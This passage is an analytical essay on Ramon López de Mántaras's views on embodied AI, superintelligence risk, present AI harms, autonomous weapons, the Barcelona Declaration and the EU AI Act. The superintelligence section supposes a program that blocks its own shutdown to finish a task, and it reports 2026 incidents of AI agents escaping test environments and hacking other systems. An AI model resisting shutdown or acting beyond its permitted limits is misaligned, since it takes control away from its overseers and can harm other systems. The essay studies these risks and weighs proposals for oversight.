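In his 2020 essay, López de Mántaras argued that nothing inside a machine can mean anything to the machine unless it has a body. This applies to both the explicit symbols of symbolic AI and the internal state of a neural network. A programmer may intend the symbol "cup" to stand for cups, but the program has only the symbol and its links to other symbols. A robot could connect "cup" to what its cameras and fingers register when it picks up a cup, and then recognise the next cup by comparing new signals with what it learned from earlier ones.

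In the BBVA OpenMind essay, López de Mántaras adds a second argument, about ability. He argues that a body's senses and limbs determine how an agent can interact with the world, and that those interactions shape what the agent learns to think about. He concludes that general intelligence requires a body.

López de Mántaras traces the idea to Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had compared AI to alchemy. Dreyfus later drew on Martin Heidegger's philosophy to argue that intelligence depends on the body's needs, pleasures and suffering as well as its movements. Dreyfus did not rule out a machine with general intelligence, but thought it would have to model all of these. A robot with a camera and a gripper would still lack most of them.

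The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the idea further in 1991, arguing that a robot needs no internal description of its surroundings because it can look at them, and that most intelligent behaviour comes from interaction without any reasoning. Some years later, he accepted that rational decisions often require an internal model. López de Mántaras takes the middle position, in which a machine has both a body and internal representations.

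López de Mántaras draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea that children develop intelligence in stages, each building on what they have already learned by acting on things. Researchers in developmental robotics try to take robots through a similar process. He thinks this approach may be the key to giving machines common sense.

The argument about ability is easier to test than the argument about meaning, and its conclusion is stronger than its premises support. Bodies plainly shape human intelligence. But López de Mántaras also says in the BBVA OpenMind essay that machines with different bodies and upbringings would have intelligences unlike ours, even if those intelligences were general. If general intelligence can take such different forms, one of them might not need a body.

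The mathematics of 2026 also makes the argument about meaning less important. If a model without a body attaches no meaning to "prime number", a system can help prove the Riemann hypothesis without that kind of meaning. López de Mántaras may be right that the model lacks it, but he would have to name a task the model cannot do as a result.

### The robot at the keyboard

His group tested a small part of this idea with iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a young child. In his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Incremental Active Learning of Sensorimotor Models in Developmental Robotics*, which López de Mántaras co-supervised, Arturo Ribes had the robot learn a virtual keyboard on a touch-sensitive table. The robot dragged a circle across a grid with a finger, and each cell produced a particular note at a particular tempo.

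The robot had to learn which positions produced which sounds. It did not simply try positions at random. It first considered several places it might touch and used its current model to simulate what it would learn from each. It then favoured the places that promised to reduce its uncertainty most. Ribes measured uncertainty by entropy, which for a list of possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is:

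H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If a note is equally likely to be in any of four places, the entropy is 2 bits. A touch that rules out two of them reduces it to 1 bit, so it is more useful than a touch that rules out none. The same principle applies to the robot, which worked with continuous positions rather than a short list.

Ribes examined what the robot had learned after 20, 80 and 200 touches. The robot then imitated a sequence a person had played on four of the virtual keys. It also learned a second model, of its own body, which corrected its aim and estimated how late its finger would arrive. This model helped significantly with the two hardest movements.

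IIIA-CSIC announced that El País had covered the work under the headline "El robot niño aprende solo" ("The child robot learns by itself"). The robot learned causes by acting, much as someone could learn that a rooster's crow doesn't cause the sunrise by silencing the rooster. But it learned only one keyboard, which makes it as specific as a chess program.

It is also unclear how much the physical body contributed. The robot needed one to learn about its own aim and timing, but a simulated finger could have learned the link between positions and notes just as well, since that link was a property of the keyboard. Simulated bodies are common in this field. *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (2026) used a simulated iCub alongside the real one, partly because the simulated robot could take up positions that would damage the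 hardware. If what matters is the ability to act and observe the results, a language model that runs code and reads the error messages already has a little of that ability.

Learning through a body can be quick. In an experiment the Valero Lab (2026) published in May, a robotic hand moved at random over a keyboard for two minutes and could then play back a melody after hearing it once. This is good evidence that acting is an efficient way to learn a physical skill, but it does not show that general intelligence requires a body.

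### How much text and video can supply

The Bankinter Innovation Foundation also cites PLATO, a DeepMind system, in support of his position. Without touching anything, PLATO learned from unlabeled videos basic facts about objects, such as that they continue to exist. This supports the idea that machines can learn about the physical world from something other than text, but weakens the claim that they must act on the world to do so.

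One objection to López de Mántaras is that a machine may be able to learn second-hand what a child learns by handling things, because text, images and video record the experience of billions of people with bodies. Language models' good answers to everyday questions support this objection. So does the fact that people who can barely move from birth can still develop general intelligence, although they do have senses.

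The best evidence for his view is that some models fail the visual puzzles described earlier, which suggests that training on huge numbers of images has not given them ordinary human sight. But more or better visual data might fix this without a body, as it did for PLATO's understanding of objects. The case for needing a body is stronger for physical tasks, such as loading the dishwasher. Whether a machine must be able to do such tasks to count as generally intelligent depends partly on the definition. Under López de Mántaras's usual definition, which compares machines with people, it probably must.

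### How far away it is

López de Mántaras gives no date for general AI. In 2020, he wrote that he could not imagine what advances an embodied general AI would require, or say whether it would ever be possible, but that researchers should not give up on it. Brockman thinks general AI has already arrived, though he does not mean the embodied kind.

López de Mántaras sensibly declines to give a date, but he has been less cautious about calling things far away. In the same essay, he called robust conversation with machines on a wide range of subjects a very distant goal, and doubted that techniques based only on analysing enormous amounts of data would achieve it. ChatGPT appeared a little over two years later. It made many mistakes, so he could at first have argued that its conversation was not robust, but that is much harder to argue now. He also cannot be confident that the advances general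 AI still needs will take a long time if he cannot imagine what they are.

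## Superintelligence, present harms and the Barcelona Declaration

In the BBVA OpenMind essay, López de Mántaras calls the singularity, the moment when machines surpass people at everything, "highly improbable", and writes that the true dangers of AI are already here. In his 2023 essay for Barcelona City Council, he adds that people may have promoted apocalyptic fears out of self-interest, to distract the public from those dangers. He usually makes these points together, but each needs its own evidence.

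### How improbable superintelligence is

His main argument is again the complexity of the brain. For this reason, he saw little scientific merit in predictions that superintelligent machines based on replicas of the brain would arrive within twenty-five years.

As with general AI, this is an objection only to building superintelligence by copying the brain. The same essay lists tasks that programs already do far better than people, such as playing chess and Go and solving logical formulas with many variables, and none of those programs copies a brain.

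The best-known route to superintelligence doesn't require one either. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, trace it to the mathematician Irving John Good, who described it in 1965. An AI that could improve its own intelligence would become better at making further improvements, and might soon become far more intelligent than people. This process could stall, for instance if each improvement were much harder to find than the last, but the complexity of the brain wouldn't affect whether it did.

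In *¿Qué es la inteligencia artificial?* (2024), López de Mántaras and Brunet count superintelligence among the myths people enjoy inventing about their machines. They cite the science writer Michael Shermer's joke that the singularity will probably come between 2525 and 9595. Shermer was talking about machines that think, are self-aware and have emotions, but a machine could be dangerous without self-awareness or emotions, and perhaps even without thinking.

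López de Mántaras and Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, wrote in 2018 that the risk of machines taking over seemed far-fetched "to researchers in the field". Many researchers did think so, but opinion was divided. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, most of whom expected "high-level machine intelligence" within a century. This doesn't show that they feared a takeover, but it makes the fear harder to dismiss.

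Even a small chance of a very large harm can deserve attention. Suppose the chance that superintelligence kills all 8 billion people is one in a thousand, a number invented for illustration:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths

Governments spend a lot to prevent far smaller disasters. But this reasoning needs some support for the probability it uses, since anybody can make up a tiny probability and multiply it by an enormous harm. López de Mántaras gives no estimate of his own, so readers can't tell whether "highly improbable" means improbable enough to ignore.

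### Whether the fear distracts from present harms

Many people share his suspicion. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on judging very large risks, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Inteligencia artificial en el debate público*, a study of Spanish digital media in the year after ChatGPT's launch, found a perception that representatives of some technology companies were emphasizing long-term risks to divert attention and hinder regulation.

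Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's current harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about current harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate risks than catastrophic ones.

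This is good evidence against the simplest version of his claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at the wrong thing. But the survey showed participants a few headlines rather than years of news coverage, and they were not ministers deciding which law to draft. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the second point, noting that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Distraction is more plausible in a parliament, because its time is limited.

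Swoboda and colleagues examine the institutional version and find its causal claims poorly supported. One such claim is that talk of doom attracts investment to AI. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the investment and the concern about doom. They also point out that many academics and others without technology executives' financial interests signed a well-known public statement about extinction. One member of Swoboda's team works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, though the team's argument can be judged independently of that.

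López de Mántaras says only that the distraction may be deliberate, and he offers no evidence about anyone's motives. A warning can be correct even if the people giving it benefit from it, and the same is true of OpenAI's claims for Astra.

### Losing control of a machine that understands nothing

He also argues that AI systems do not have intentions and never will. With Brunet, he writes that particular people, not machines, will want to control us.

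A machine can be hard to control even if it doesn't want power. Suppose a program has to finish a long calculation and an engineer is about to switch it off. If the program selects whichever action makes finishing most likely, it may block the switch, even if it doesn't fear death or understand what the calculation is for. Philosophers call keeping itself running an instrumental goal, a step that helps with almost any task. *ARCHES* therefore argues that AI could threaten human existence without being general, superintelligent or even at human level.

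Misuse of AI could also cause a catastrophe without superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues describe how researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and used it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. López de Mántaras already worries about malicious use, so he could accept this risk without changing his mind about the singularity.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents show that AI can act outside the limits its developers set, whether or not it understands what it is doing, but they do not show that superintelligence is near. They also blur López de Mántaras's division between present harms and future dangers, because a hack by an escaped agent is both a present harm and a small loss of control.

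Three Spanish AI experts interviewed for Agencia SINC's *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades* called talk of extinction a smokescreen, but wanted recent hacks by language models to be treated as "cybercrimes" and the developers to answer for them. That would put responsibility on people, as López de Mántaras wishes, but someone would still have to work out how to contain future agents.

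In September 2026, López de Mántaras warned that as AI systems get better at acting autonomously, it can become harder to determine what they are doing. He noted that OpenAI had acknowledged that the model Astra was harder to monitor, and called this "not good news". He made this criticism even though he thinks Astra has no general intelligence and no grasp of meaning. His concern is close to that of researchers who worry about losing control of AI, though he rejects their more distant predictions.

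In an earlier essay for BBVA OpenMind, López de Mántaras wrote that future machines would have intelligences unlike ours and "therefore alien to our values and human needs". He agreed with the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that no machine should make decisions entirely on its own if they require wisdom gained from human experience.

In his 2020 essay, López de Mántaras also reported a proposal by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, for controlling a general AI. Russell would make machines uncertain about what people want, so that they ask before acting and let people switch them off. An example shows why uncertainty might help. A robot is considering a plan worth 10 points if its owner likes it (a 60% chance) and −10 if its owner hates it (a 40% chance). Being switched off is worth 0.

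Act without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Let the owner decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A robot designed to maximise this score will let the owner decide. If it were certain that she would like the plan, both options would be worth 10, and asking would have no advantage. The example assumes that the owner judges correctly and that engineers can build in the right kind of uncertainty, but neither is guaranteed.

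In *A good artificial intelligence system would anticipate the outbreak*, a Barcelona City Council interview from the Covid-19 pandemic, López de Mántaras called Russell's proposal interesting but said it "touches on science fiction". That description is harder to defend now that agents have escaped from tests. The problem Russell wants to solve is real, though his solution may not work.

### The harms he names and his remedies

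López de Mántaras is more convincing about present harms. He says that search engines, recommendation systems and phone assistants can infer what we think and how we feel from data we hand over voluntarily. He wants people to have a right to a copy of all the data they generate and to decide who may use it. His other concerns include political manipulation, mass surveillance, excessive trust in AI and the power of a few large companies.

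His main example of bias is an American system that advised judges on parole by estimating whether a prisoner would reoffend. It discriminated against African Americans because its training data was biased against them. In his telling, one prisoner won an appeal because nobody could explain the system's advice. He does not name the case. The best-known American challenge to such a tool, *State v. Loomis* (2016), ended differently when the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using risk scores in sentencing, with warnings about their limits.

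He has since added energy use and loss of skills. Forgenex's *Generative AI is an energy and cognitive dead end* (2026), an IT company's adaptation of a ComputerWorld interview, reports him saying that generative AI consumes "5 or 10%" as much energy as a large country. The figure is too vague to check, since he names neither the country nor the year. He also says that writing is thinking, so students who leave their writing to AI give up the thinking too. Businesses that leave all their software development to AI risk being stuck if the supplier raises its prices or its service fails.

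He proposes several remedies:

- Governments should regulate AI, and ban it where the risk is extreme.
- Developers should test algorithms for bias before release, in something like the periodic inspection that cars undergo.
- Schools should teach people to judge the risks of technology, and universities should teach ethics to scientists and engineers.
- Countries should break up the largest technology companies.
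- Researchers should combine generative AI with older methods and apply it to specific problems, which he expects to be less wasteful.

Breaking up the companies would address their power most directly. It would do less about surveillance, which small companies can also sell, and stronger competition might make developers rush. Testing and regulation are therefore necessary whatever the companies' size.

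### Autonomous weapons

His most detailed argument for a ban is about weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. In the BBVA OpenMind essay, he judges them by three principles that govern armed conflict.

Discrimination means telling combatants from civilians, and surrendering soldiers from those preparing to attack. The difference may lie in a small movement or in what happened a minute earlier. Proportionality forbids disproportionate force, so a commander has to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Precaution means minimising casualties and damage, for example by waiting until a street is empty. López de Mántaras thinks all three principles are extraordinarily difficult to evaluate, and therefore almost impossible for an AI to obey.

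Defenders of these weapons reply that soldiers also break the rules, sometimes out of fear or revenge, which machines do not feel. Machines should therefore be compared with real soldiers, not perfect ones. His practical argument then depends on evidence about how the two compare, and better technology could weaken it. For now, AI models do poorly on simple visual puzzles, which is good reason to doubt that they could reliably recognise a surrender.

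His other argument is that it would be "indecent" to delegate the decision to kill to machines, even if they could one day follow the principles. He does not explain why, but his 2023 essay suggests a reason. People are moral agents and machines are not, so a machine cannot be held responsible for a death. Launching the weapon might make a commander responsible, but it is hardly the same as deciding to kill a particular person, especially if the commander could not foresee whom the weapon would target.

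López de Mántaras and Brunet want an expert to check the output of military AI and take responsibility for the final decision. That will protect people only if the expert has the time and information to disagree. An expert who approves a list of targets in seconds does little more than trust the machine, and excessive trust is one of the harms López de Mántaras warns about.

### The Barcelona Declaration

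Many of these ideas appear in the Barcelona Declaration, a statement on how Europe should develop and use AI. It came out of a meeting that Steels and López de Mántaras organised at the CosmoCaixa science museum on 7 and 8 March 2017. On the first day, a small workshop discussed whether AI was ready for large-scale use and how it was affecting society. The second day was open to the public and ended with Steels presenting the declaration, which most participants signed.

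In *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence* (2018), the two organisers explain that they wanted a European debate, because most existing initiatives were British or American. They also wanted to hear from AI researchers and developers, since social scientists, lawyers and consultants had dominated the discussion.

The declaration has eight points. B·Debate's *Inteligencia artificial* (2018), the organisers' synopsis of the meeting, presents it as a code of conduct with six points, leaving out scope and treating investment separately. The point on scope covers both systems built from explicit human knowledge and systems that learn from data, and the signatories expect the best results from combining them. On investment, they call for much more European funding, with stable support for laboratories and resources that everyone can use. In the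 last point, on maintaining human knowledge, they call it "a very serious mistake" to replace employees on the assumption that human intelligence is no longer needed.

The other five points set conditions for using AI.

Prudence means being honest, without hype or scare stories, about what AI can do and what it needs to work, such as enough good data. Steels and López de Mántaras illustrate the lack of prudence with press coverage of a Facebook experiment in which two programs learned to negotiate and began producing odd, repetitive English. A British tabloid compared this to *The Terminator* and reported that Facebook had shut the experiment down, although the researchers had never mentioned stopping it for that reason.

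To ensure that AI applications are reliable, the signatories want a European agency, or a network of national ones, to validate them independently before widespread use. Developers normally test a system on examples they kept out of its training, but real-world conditions may differ from those examples. In 2018, the organisers admitted that certifying AI would be much harder than certifying a refrigerator. Certifying a language model is harder still because it has no single function to test.

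Under the accountability principle, anyone affected by an AI decision would have a right to an explanation they can understand and to challenge the decision with reasoned arguments. Meeting these requirements would be a condition of deployment. The organisers later added that a good explanation should show why the system produced one result and not another. For example, someone refused a loan might learn that a slightly higher income would have been enough. Current chatbots readily write such explanations, but a plausible one may not give the real reason for the decision.

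Identity means that people should always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and be able to trace who is responsible for the machine. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that booked restaurant tables by phone and said "uh" like a person. After a backlash, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. López de Mántaras has since adopted Daniel Dennett's comparison of counterfeit people to counterfeit money, which is dangerous because it destroys trust in real money.

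On autonomy, the declaration's signatories asked for clear rules that limit what AI systems may do by themselves and settle who is responsible when they fail. They wrote that some worries about AI overtaking people belonged "more in the domain of science fiction than reality". They still considered limits on autonomous systems an important challenge, and the escapes of 2026 have made it look more urgent than it did in 2017.

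Steels and López de Mántaras wrote in 2018 that the declaration had raised awareness and given "additional impetus" to government initiatives in several countries, including the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark and Britain. They said some parliamentary hearings had cited its recommendations, but acknowledged that concrete action and stable funding were still rare. Its separate influence is hard to measure, because they were assessing their own document and similar codes were circulating at the time.

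### How the EU AI Act compares

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, overlaps with the declaration in several places, but that does not show that one led to the other. The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing.

| Declaration, 2017 | EU AI Act, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prudence | Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data and disclose the system's limits |
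| Reliability | Developers assess most high-risk systems themselves, and outside bodies assess some |
| Accountability | People can ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems |
| Identity | Chatbots must make clear that they are machines, unless this is obvious |
| Autonomy | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems, but liability is mostly left to other laws |

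The EU's AI Act matches the Barcelona Declaration most closely on identity and least on reliability, because no European agency validates AI applications before release. The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, which include large language models. The Act also bans some manipulation and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public. But it exempts military systems, so it does not regulate autonomous weapons.

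In an interview adapted by Forgenex, López de Mántaras complains that Europe is "rolling out the red carpet" for technology companies. He says the EU gave in to technology lobbies, delayed the law until 2027 and spared companies from having to publish their energy and water consumption.

He is partly right. The EU postponed most of the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponed requirements cover hiring, credit and policing, where the harms he describes are already happening. Companies had lobbied for a delay, although the Commission said it was needed because the technical standards were not ready. Other parts of the law already apply. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its first duties for developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Those developers generally have to document their models'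 energy use for regulators, but they don't have to publish it.
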